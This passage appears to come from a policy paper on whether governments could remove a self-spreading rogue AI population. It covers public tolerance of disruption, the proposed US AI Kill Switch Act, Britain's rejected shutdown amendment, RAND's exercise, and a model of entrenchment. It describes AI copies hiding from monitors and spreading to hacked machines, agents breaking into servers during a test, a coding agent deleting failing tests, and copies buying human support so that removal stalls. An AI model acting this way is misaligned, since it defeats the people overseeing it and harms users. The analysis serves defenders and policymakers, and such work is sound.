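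OpenAI never claimed to be removing GPT-4o to stop an attack, so the episode shows how people react when they see no danger to justify their loss. Some users were attached to GPT-4o, whereas Fable's customers had only three days to grow attached to it. If a rogue population ran on a model that people loved, a few of them might refuse to report a copy or even hide one.

### What raises tolerance and what erodes it

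A visible threat can change people's behaviour more than a government order does. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data from spring 2020 to compare American businesses across boundaries where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits to businesses fell by about 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Most people were staying away anyway, especially where more people nearby were dying. Nobody can see a rogue AI spreading through a neighbour's router, so a government would need some other way to convince people of the threat, without relying on classified information.

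Short measures are easier to bear, as the weakening after four months suggests, but promising a short measure and then repeatedly extending it may be worse than giving an honest estimate. People also seem to need some evidence that the sacrifice is necessary in their own case. A positive test gave them that evidence, while a cough could have had another cause.

Fairness matters because people find it easier to comply with rules if they can afford to, and they resent rules that the powerful ignore. On 22 May 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were following more than 40,000 people, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England over the next few days, with no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. It is harder to show that the scandal changed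 behaviour, because England was relaxing its rules at the time. A shutdown that exempted a few large companies' own AI systems could cause similar resentment.

Trust affects support even when the measure stays much the same. In the POLITICO poll, 49% of Kamala Harris's voters supported building more data centres in the United States, but only 28% supported President Trump's push to build them for AI. Because the second question added both Trump and AI, his name may not account for the whole drop. Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined less in countries where people generally trust one another.

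The United States would start with low public trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Support for the kill switch differs little by party, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in favour. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The parties' agreement on the kill switch might not last once a shutdown was disrupting people's lives and was associated with a particular president.

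### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of the evidence is that the public accepts more disruption than officials expect. Whitty expected people to tire of Covid restrictions, but most put up with them for months, which few would have agreed to in advance. Voters also support spending on disaster prevention more than state legislators think. On this reading, a government that hesitates to order a week-long shutdown of a model because it fears a public backlash is misjudging the public.

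The other reading is that stated support often falls sharply when a measure would cost people money or inconvenience them. A cost of $10 a month halved support for a data centre, most people with symptoms did not isolate as they had said they would, and a company with hundreds of millions of users gave way within about a day over a chatbot's personality. Even so, 36% would still pay $40 a month for the climate, and half of those infected in England isolated without a law, but a government can't run a national shutdown with the support of only a third of the country.

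The first reading fits cases in which people could see the danger and knew almost everyone shared the burden. The second fits cases in which they saw little danger or had to bear the burden alone. Responses to a small rogue AI population would probably fall into the second group, because the AIs would have done little visible damage and each suspension or block would affect scattered individuals. People might tolerate far more after an attack on hospitals or banks, but by then the AI population could be much larger.

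## What governments have been willing to order or refuse

Even if the public would accept a shutdown, officials would need the legal power to order one. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed such a power in the United States in July 2026. In Britain, a group of MPs proposed one that spring, and the government rejected it in September. The two proposals show what disruption lawmakers were ready to authorise. A simulated crisis run by RAND, the research organisation, suggests what officials might do with the power.

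### What would trigger an American order

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model and to cut off one user or all of them. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

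| Covered incident | Harm needed before an order |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| "Loss of control": the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |
| Other unintended conduct | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |

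The first three would let the government act while a rogue population was still small and had done no visible damage. The third is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and software companies see this regularly.

All four of the bill's definitions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the bill didn't apply, although the break-in happened on another company's servers. In June, the government complained that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, a problem that doesn't clearly fit any of the four definitions. Yet Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to both events.

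An order can go only to a company that offers the system to others. If copies of a downloaded model were running on hacked machines, there might be no such company.

### How the bill treats people who lose service

An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This test compares the measure only with the threat, so under the rule *p* × *s* × *H* > *C*, the Secretary would have to consider *H*, the harm if nobody acts, but could ignore *s*, the share of that harm the order would prevent, and *C*, the collateral cost to users.

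The bill addresses collateral harm earlier, when the department writes rules about what companies must be able to do. The Secretary must then consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated response, with options such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary doesn't have to adopt any of these options, and the part of the bill on emergency orders doesn't repeat either duty.

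In an imagined case with 10 million Fable users, falling back on an older model cut the loss from $20 million a day to $2 million.

Users would hear about an order only after the Secretary had issued it, and then only "to the extent practicable". Not requiring advance warning makes sense, because a rogue AI with access to its operator's email would receive the warning too.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would fail if there was no decision by then. In the example above, users could lose up to $140 million over those seven days without a backup, or $14 million with one. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, and such courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it.

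The bill gives users no appeal and no compensation. A clinic that relied on the model would depend on the company to object on its behalf, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might not. The clinic might also struggle to find out whether the order had been necessary, because freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline.

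One argument for leaving out compensation is that an official who had to find $140 million might hesitate too long. Congress could avoid most of that problem by paying claims from a separate fund.

Under the bill, a company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems, so it could hardly refuse. A company that earned $50 billion a year from them, or $137 million a day, might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting everything down. The more serious threat to a large company is therefore probably a court order, which the bill lets the Attorney General seek.

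Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. On the day they introduced it, six House members from both parties proposed a different approach, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Their bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, so the first cost would fall on developers, before anything has gone wrong.

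### The British proposal

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the amendment, which had 11 other sponsors, including two Conservatives.

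British ministers would have needed evidence of a much greater danger than the American bill requires, but they could have acted before the catastrophe happened. A small population of rogue AIs hiding from its monitors could trigger the American power but probably not the British one.

The amendment contains no proportionality test and no list of milder measures. It would also have required the operator to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. In a building with 200 tenants, the 199 with no connection to the AI might therefore have stayed offline after the danger had passed.

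The amendment is stricter on accountability than the American bill. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The High Court could also have ordered compensation. But the amendment attaches compensation to enforcement powers for use when a minister believes that someone has broken the rules or is about to. Read literally, it offers no compensation to an operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once, or to the data centre's customers.

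ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group, which also backs the American bill, worked with Sobel on the proposal. Computer Weekly links the proposal to worries about new models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and lists autonomous AI cyberattacks among the risks it was meant to cover.

When the Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation" (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). That is as good a reason to be careful about turning data centres off as it is to protect them from a rogue AI.

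Other speeches that day suggest that the collateral damage would be hard to estimate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said she had asked for seven years how much the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody in government tracked this. A minister might therefore have to close a data centre without knowing which public services ran in it. MPs also worried about hidden kill switches in imported equipment. One said that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of Chinese buses. An attacker or a rogue AI could also try to use any switch that officials can operate remotely.

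### Why Britain refused

On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. Taken at face value, this means the Cabinet Office doubts that a power to shut AI down would work, which is reasonable because many of the models that British people use run on computers abroad.

Suppose that 3% of a rogue AI's copies ran in British data centres and that the total number of copies doubled every three days. Shutting down every data centre in Britain would cause a national emergency and achieve almost nothing, because the AI would replace the lost copies in about three hours. If 60% of the copies were in Britain, replacing them would take about four days.

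The calculation is less favourable to the government if the danger is local. If a single AI system in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, switching off that data centre might prevent most of the harm. The amendment would have covered this case too.

The same government was asking Parliament for disruptive powers of its own. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order organisations that run or supply essential services to stop using a supplier's products, or to remove or disable them. Ministers could do so only if they considered the order necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim. They would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier, and allow reasonable time for any work they ordered. They could skip the consultation, and keep the order secret,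 if national security required it.

These clauses don't mention AI, but ministers could presumably use them to make a power company disconnect a dangerous model. They would apply even if the model's supplier were abroad, where an off switch for British data centres wouldn't work. They would keep the model out of essential services but wouldn't stop it from running elsewhere.

The refusal therefore looks more like doubt about effectiveness than a general unwillingness to accept collateral costs. It is hard to be sure, because "it wouldn't work" is easier for a government to say than "the collateral costs would be too high", particularly when the country is trying to attract investment in data centres. A fairer test would be to offer the government a narrower power, such as a switch for cases in which the AI was known to be running in Britain. A government worried only about effectiveness should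 be willing to accept that. If it refused, collateral costs would be the likelier explanation.

### RAND's simulated crisis

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The last group was all officials. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first half of the two-hour exercise, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

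RAND reports that all four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but also questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They asked which systems were most at risk, how to disconnect only those, and what the economic and social effects would be. In the terms of the rule, they wanted estimates of *s* and *C* before they acted, and none existed.

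They were more willing to take what they called no-regret measures, which make sense whoever the attacker is. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Beyond those measures, the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, participants wanted China to join an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

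This uncertainty favours small measures. Suppose that mobilising against China is worth 100 points if China is guilty and does 150 points of damage if it isn't. Mobilising is then worthwhile only if officials are more than 60% sure. Isolating a suspect data centre may be worth 30 points in either case, so officials can do it straight away.

The second half of the exercise removed the uncertainty, but by then many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They still looked for ways to counterattack, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They raised the most destructive options when the chance of success was already low.

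Some participants in every group also wanted AI research to continue through the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. They would presumably have opposed an order to shut down every advanced model. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

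RAND summarises the discussions without counting votes, so readers can't tell how many participants would have signed a particular order. None of them faced angry customers or an election afterwards. The exercise also began with 26 deaths, so it is weak evidence of what officials would do about rogue AIs that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Acting wrongly or acting late

An official deciding whether to order a shutdown can go wrong in two ways. Let *W* be the cost to her of ordering an unnecessary one, *M* the cost to her of missing a real threat, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. If she thinks only of her own position, she acts when

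*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a mistaken shutdown would hurt an official three times as much as a missed threat, she waits to order one until she is 75% sure the threat is real. If a missed threat would hurt her nine times as much as a mistaken shutdown, she orders the shutdown once she is 10% sure.

Officials and companies seem to worry more about acting wrongly until harm is visible, and then more about acting late. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test in June 2026, when the agents had done no obvious damage. In RAND's exercise, where people had already died, uncertainty about further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Waiting for visible harm makes a rogue population harder to remove, because a shutdown does the most good while there are few copies.

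The Commerce Department's order against Fable and Mythos is an exception, because the government acted on a possible danger before anyone had reported an attack. The order targeted foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections, so *W* may have looked small. The department may also not have realized that Anthropic would have to cut off Americans too.

The American bill would keep *W* low for the Secretary because users could neither appeal nor claim compensation. That makes both early and unnecessary orders more likely. Large AI companies could push *W* back up by lobbying, but they would do so to protect their revenue, and their interests only partly overlap with those of their users.

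### Commercial and strategic rivalry

Supporters of the American bill argue that it would help the industry. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let drivers go fast, and expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers from those that can't. That is plausible while shutdowns remain rare. But if a company had to switch off its model for a month, its customers could move to a competitor, possibly a foreign one, within hours.

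Other countries risk having a foreign government shut off the AI they use. During the June shutdown, Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, tried to get British access restored. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports a source's view that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Washington lifted the controls for everyone about two weeks after imposing them. In a survey by Proton, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*. Proton sells alternatives to American cloud services, so it benefits from that worry. Despite such concerns, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy to reduce Britain's reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

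A government may also own or sponsor the model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that put senior German, Dutch and French officials in this position. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials in that situation would have to weigh the damage against the loss of a national project, knowing that foreign competitors stood to gain from a suspension.

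The incentive to wait for others is strongest when copies are spread across rival countries. Suppose two countries each host half of a population that doubles every three days, and a shutdown would cost each of them $1 billion. If both act, they remove every copy. If only one does, it pays $1 billion and the population returns to its old size in three days. Each would be willing to act if it trusted the other, but neither has a reason to go first. RAND's participants wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, so the two governments could coordinate. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting an American emergency. Turning off many of its own computers would make the United States easier to exploit.

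## Whether delay lets a rogue population become too costly to remove

A country that waits for its rival to act first loses little if removing a rogue population would be no more disruptive next month than it is today. But a growing population occupies more machines and sits behind more shared addresses, so removing it disrupts more people. If that disruption passes the tolerance ceiling before anyone acts, the population has become entrenched. Defenders could still remove it, but nobody with the authority to order the removal would accept the disruption.

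### A model of entrenchment

Let *N*₀ be the number of copies when defenders find the population, *D* the number of days it takes to double, and *k* the number of innocent customers disrupted for each copy removed. After *t* days, removing every copy would disrupt

*k* × *N*₀ × 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>

customers. If the public and the government will accept at most *T* disrupted customers, the cost reaches this ceiling after

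*D* × log₂(*T* / (*k* × *N*₀))

days. Suppose that defenders find 100 copies, that the number doubles every 10 days, that each removal disrupts 20 customers, and that the ceiling is 100,000. Removing every copy on the first day would disrupt 2,000 customers. The cost passes the ceiling after about 56 days, when there are 5,000 copies. Doubling the ceiling buys only 10 more days, because the population doubles in that time too.

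Organisations can easily take 56 days to act. The first signs of forbidden internet access appeared in late May 2026, and OpenAI stopped its test runs seven or eight weeks later, in July.

All the numbers in the example are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Copies when cost reaches the ceiling | Days until then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 56 |
| Ceiling of 200,000 customers | 10,000 | 66 |
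| Ceiling of 10 million customers | 500,000 | 123 |
| 2 customers disrupted per copy | 50,000 | 90 |
| 200 customers disrupted per copy | 500 | 23 |
| 1,000 copies when found | 5,000 | 23 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 5,000 | 17 |
| Doubling every 30 days | 5,000 | 169 |

The growth rate matters most. Slowing growth so that the population doubles every 20 days would give defenders another 56 days, as much time as they would gain by raising the ceiling 50-fold. A ceiling of 100,000 may well be too low, since the American government's order in June cut off a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. But a ceiling 100 times higher would add only about two months.

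The growth rate is also what specialists know least about. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap household devices to double within days. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that running a small model on cheap televisions isn't a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but said nobody yet knows how likely that is.

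### When the ceiling rises with the harm

So far the ceiling has stayed fixed, but people will probably accept more disruption once they have seen some harm. Let *v* be the number of people each copy visibly harms per day, and *m* the number of extra disrupted customers that the public will accept for each victim. In a population that doubles steadily, the total number of past victims stays roughly in proportion to the current number of copies. Cost therefore never catches up with the ceiling if

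*m* × *v* × *D* / ln 2 ≥ *k*

Suppose that each copy harms one person a week and each victim raises the ceiling by 10 customers. If the population doubles every 10 days, there have been about two victims for every copy now running. The ceiling therefore rises by nearly 21 customers per copy while the cost of removal rises by 20 customers, so the population never becomes entrenched.

This result is sensitive to reporting delays and to how fast the population grows. If news of each victim takes ten days to reach the public, the ceiling reflects only half of the victims, and cost passes it after about 67 days. Fast growth weakens the result even more. A population that doubles every three days has harmed only about 0.6 people per copy at any given size, because most of its copies are only a few days old. Cost then passes the ceiling after about 18 days, only a day or two later than if nobody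 reacted to the harm.

A rogue population also won't become entrenched if it runs out of suitable machines. If only 4,000 machines are both vulnerable and powerful enough, removing every copy would disrupt at most 80,000 customers. Shared addresses also limit the disruption, because blocking an address used by ten copies disrupts its innocent users only once. However, the last copies are usually the hardest to find, as in the earlier example of repeated sweeps.

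### What invasive plants suggest

Governments have tried to eradicate invasive plants and plant pests hundreds of times, at scales from a single greenhouse to several countries. These campaigns can show how much harder eradication becomes as an infestation grows.

*Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites Rejmánek and Pitcairn's analysis of 53 infestations. The chance of successful eradication was about 50% for infested areas between 0.1 and 1 hectare, and about 25% for those between 100 and 1,000 hectares. The chance therefore halved over a 1,000-fold increase in area, or about ten doublings, which is a much gentler decline than it would be in a model with a single cut-off.

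Cost may set a firmer limit. In the same survey, the cost of eradicating a plant rose so quickly with area that the researchers doubted anyone could clear one from more than 1,000 hectares. Across many eradications of plants and mammals, the cost per hectare fell by roughly 10% each time the area doubled, so the total still rose by about 80%. If the collateral cost of removing rogue copies followed the same pattern, it would pass the ceiling after about 67 days instead of 56.

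Two studies differ on whether delay matters in itself. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested several commonly suggested factors on 136 campaigns and found that only the extent of the infestation, not reaction time, was significantly related to the outcome. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, applied more flexible methods to 173 campaigns, about half of them successful. They found that starting within four years of noticing the problem improved the odds of success, as did starting before the infestation reached a critical size. Both results make sense if delay does harm mainly by letting the infestation grow. This is also what the model implies, because waiting does no harm when *D* is very long.

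The data have two opposing biases. Authorities rarely attempt an eradication that looks hopeless, so the largest infestations are under-represented, and the success rate probably falls more steeply with size than the data show. But the 2012 study also counted campaigns still running at the end of 2009 as failures, and large campaigns take longer, which exaggerates the effect of size.

These studies offer almost no evidence about the tolerance ceiling. Pluess and colleagues looked for records of each campaign's cost and how well local people accepted it. They found even rough cost estimates for fewer than half of the campaigns, and records of acceptance were so rare that they left it out. The plant studies therefore support the claim that removal gets harder and more expensive as a population grows, but they can't show that rising costs make governments give up. The best example of that is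 still a single case, Florida's campaign against citrus canker.

A plant can be controlled without being eradicated. Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, resurveyed 279 plant infestations in the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles after nearly 20 years of treatment. Only 23% had disappeared, and larger ones were less likely to have done so, but about 86% had shrunk. More frequent treatment produced larger reductions.

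Keeping a rogue population small would disrupt far more customers than eradicating it, because the population would grow back within days. Suppose that defenders repeatedly let it double from 2,500 copies to 5,000 and then remove 2,500. If each round disrupts 50,000 customers and comes every ten days, that makes about 1.8 million disruptions a year. Removing all 5,000 copies once would disrupt 100,000 customers. A government that rejected eradication as too disruptive would cause more disruption by the third round of control, though the public might accept many small disruptions more easily than one large one.

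### Conficker

The Conficker worm is the closest known case of a self-spreading population that outlasted a well-organised response. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

Each day, computers infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 new domain names, any of which the worm's author could register to send them orders. Microsoft, domain registries, security companies and researchers formed a working group to register or block the names first. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange for more than 100 countries to help block them. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review based on interviews with members, the group mostly succeeded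 in keeping the author from controlling the infected computers. The group considered the infections that remained on millions of machines its biggest failure, though some members doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the records of the seized domains to follow infections in 62 countries for almost six years. The number of infected machines grew until around the end of 2010, when the worm had probably run out of vulnerable computers. It then fell by a median of 37% a year. At that rate, about 6% of the machines infected at the peak would still be infected six years later. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended.

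Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers about infected customers and helped with repairs, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been people who rarely updated or replaced their systems. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after a clean-up.

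Conficker persisted for a somewhat different reason from the one the entrenchment model gives. Providers could have cut infected customers off until they repaired their machines, and no public outcry stopped them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers thought the worm too harmless to bother with once its author had lost control of it. The ceiling stayed low because the harm seemed low. Those providers were partly mistaken, because the infected machines were open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in Conficker's records. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

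The episode also shows that visible harm can spur police to act. In April 2009, a version of the worm began selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. Police stepped up their efforts and arrested several people in 2011. But the arrests left the computers infected, and a rogue population might have no gang behind it to arrest.

The remaining Conficker infections did little because they depended on commands that never came. A rogue AI copy that carries its own model needs no commands, so a million remaining copies would keep working and trying to spread to new machines. But if defenders could stop that spread, the population would shrink as people replaced their devices, halving about every 18 months at Conficker's rate.

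### A shutdown that came too late

Former government officials and well-known AI specialists took part in a scenario exercise in Washington that drew on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to one participant, when an AI conspicuously went rogue, the players shut AI down internationally and had all the servers unplugged. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find some way to regain power.

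The players tolerated about the most disruptive measure available but were too slow to carry it out. The rogue population was only a few copies on a few machines, which would count as tiny in the model. Removing them would have disrupted hardly anyone if defenders had known where they were. They were dangerous because each one was so capable. Delay can therefore be harmful even when the number of copies stays small, and defenders who only counted copies would get no warning.

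The account is weak evidence about the real world. It comes from one person's memory, and the players judged how the story would end without playing it out. The exercise also assumed that the AI could outwit everybody, which guaranteed that it would win. The participant sees a lesson in favor of restraint, because the players had switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight the rogue one. Taking the same measure sooner would have left them with the same problem if a single copy had escaped.

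### The case for waiting

People who favour waiting can point out that entrenchment depends on what the public will accept at the time, so a sudden rise in tolerance can end it. Such rises do happen. Within a few weeks in March 2020, Britain went from very few restrictions to a popular national lockdown. If an attack on hospitals raised the ceiling in the example from 100,000 disrupted customers to 50 million, a population that had become entrenched on day 56 would be removable again until day 146.

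Removal may also become less disruptive with practice. Defenders can learn from each captured copy, such as from the passwords it tried or the wallet it paid from. If they could halve the number of customers disrupted per copy every 20 days, total disruption would double every 20 days and take 113 days to reach the ceiling. Halving it every ten days would keep the total from rising. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* notes that clearing islands of invasive mammals has become cheaper as people have gained experience.

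Effective control can matter more than a fast response. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health* reports simulations of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that insects carry from plant to plant. When insect control worked well, the simulated campaigns eradicated the disease in every scenario, even if crews took 65 days to respond. When it worked badly, eradication required detecting the disease a year earlier, felling trees within 30 days, and using a felling radius of 100 metres instead of 50.

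False alarms are also a danger. The officials behind the 1976 swine flu vaccination lost much of their credibility over one. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real and that acting on a false one lowers the ceiling by a fifth. A government that acts on every alarm will go through nine false ones, on average, before it meets a real population. By then its ceiling will have fallen from 100,000 customers to about 13,000, leaving it 27 days to act instead of 56. A government that spent two weeks checking each alarm and avoided all nine mistakes would still have 42 days left. Sourbut likewise warns that confused talk about rogue AI could lead people to overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

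These are good reasons not to treat every day of delay as a disaster, but they don't all favour waiting. Defenders gain experience by removing copies, so the argument from practice favours starting early on a small scale. The rogue copies may learn too. Conficker's author increased the number of domain names 200-fold within months of the first blocks, and invasive rats can't do anything comparable. A false alarm should also reduce trust less if the measure taken was small. In the example, acting on the first day disrupts 2,000 people, which might not make the national news.

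The riskiest of these arguments relies on a jump in public tolerance. Defenders would have to wait for an attack bad enough to shock the public, and accept that it would have victims. The attack would also have to come while removal is still technically possible. By day 146 there would be 2.5 million copies, and defenders would need to find almost all of them.

### When rogue copies have human defenders

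A rogue population need not do visible harm. If the copies quietly paid for the computing they used, the public would have no reason to accept more disruption to remove them, and some people might defend copies that sold something useful.

Suppose each copy sells cheap translation or bookkeeping through a front company and has 30 regular customers. Removing a copy would then disrupt 50 people instead of 20, and total disruption would pass the ceiling after 43 days, when there were only 2,000 copies. The customers would probably be more vocal than the other 20 people, because they would know what they had lost and who had taken it away. Protests by ChatGPT users brought GPT-4o back in about a day.

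Removing the copies would also hurt people other than their customers. If 5,000 copies each paid $30 a day for computing power, hosting companies would collect about $55 million a year from them. If a copy had issued tokens, as agents on Spore.fun do, the holders would lose money when it was removed. Workers hired by a copy for jobs it couldn't do itself would lose income. Some of these people would not know they were dealing with a rogue AI. Others might know and sincerely argue that it had harmed nobody and charged less than its competitors. They might be right about any particular copy, which would make the case for removing the whole population harder to explain.

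It is debatable whether customers' losses should count as collateral cost. A shopkeeper who thought she was buying from an ordinary company is as innocent as anyone behind a blocked address, but someone who knowingly bought from a rogue AI took a risk, much as an investor does. Both would probably complain to politicians.

Selling services, however, exposes the copies, because advertising, answering customers and receiving payments leave a trail that would help defenders find them without disrupting others. Many customers would also leave once they learned who their supplier was. It is hard for a population to trade widely and stay hidden, so the copies whose removal would meet the most opposition may also be the easiest to identify.

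Popularity didn't seem to protect invasive plants either. Pluess and colleagues found that in natural and semi-natural habitats, eradication was more likely to succeed against ornamental plants that had escaped from cultivation. But only seven of the campaigns they studied involved these plants, and gardeners may not care much about the removal of wild plants if they can keep the ones at home.

A peaceful record would be weak evidence of what the copies would do later. A population that meant no harm and one that was waiting until its removal would be too disruptive would behave the same way in the meantime. Customers would have equally good experiences with either, so defenders of the copies couldn't settle the matter by citing that record.

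### Which observations would settle the argument

The people who fear entrenchment and the people who favour waiting disagree about the direction of one ratio:

*R* = *k* × *N* / *T*

Here *N* is the current number of copies, so *R* is the cost of removing them all divided by the cost people will accept. Entrenchment begins when *R* reaches 1. If *R* rises over several doublings, delay is making the population harder to remove. If *R* falls, tolerance and detection are improving faster than the population is growing.

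Delay can raise *R* even if tolerance and detection improve in the meantime. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each removal disrupts 20 customers and the ceiling is 100,000, so *R* is 0.2. Over the next 20 days, the number of copies rises to 4,000, better detection cuts the disruption to 12 customers per copy, and a widely reported attack raises the ceiling to 150,000. *R* rises to 0.32 despite both improvements, because the number of copies has quadrupled.

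Defenders could estimate *N* by searching a random sample of networks, and *k* by counting complaints and successful appeals after each removal. The ceiling is harder to observe, because its exact level is unknown until a measure exceeds it. Pollsters could get closer by asking the same question every month about one specific measure, such as three days without a particular cloud service to remove a known population. If support rose soon after each attack and stayed high, that would favour those who want to wait, while a rise that took months, or that reversed as soon as news coverage faded, would favour those who fear entrenchment.

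The same poll could test the other claims. A fall in support after a false alarm would show how much the mistake had reduced trust, especially if support held steady in countries that had raised no alarm. Pollsters could also test whether useful copies gain defenders by comparing places where copies sold services with places where they only stole computing power. If both had suffered similar harm but support for removal was lower where the copies had customers, the customers would be a likely reason.

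The population keeps growing, however, while defenders measure the trend. If it started at 100 copies and they took three readings ten days apart, removal would disrupt 8,000 customers by the last reading, up from 2,000 at the first. Defenders who were confident they had found a rogue population that small would do better to remove it than to study it. The ratio is more useful for a population discovered late, when removal would already cause a large part of the disruption that the public will accept.

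## Ways to make drastic measures cheaper and more acceptable

Defenders can postpone entrenchment by reducing the disruption caused by removing each copy or by raising the amount of disruption that people will accept. In the example that began with 100 copies, halving the number of innocent customers disrupted per copy would delay entrenchment by ten days. Several methods could help, but nobody has tried them against a rogue population, and a rogue AI could exploit each one.

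### Throttling before suspension

Throttling limits how fast an account or machine can do something, but doesn't cut it off. It is a natural first step in a graduated response, and the AI Kill Switch Act mentions slowing a model down as an alternative to suspending it. Throttling works well when innocent users rarely need the speed that a spreading program needs. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed limiting how often a computer could connect to machines it had not recently contacted. Ordinary users make few such connections, while a fast worm may try hundreds a second.

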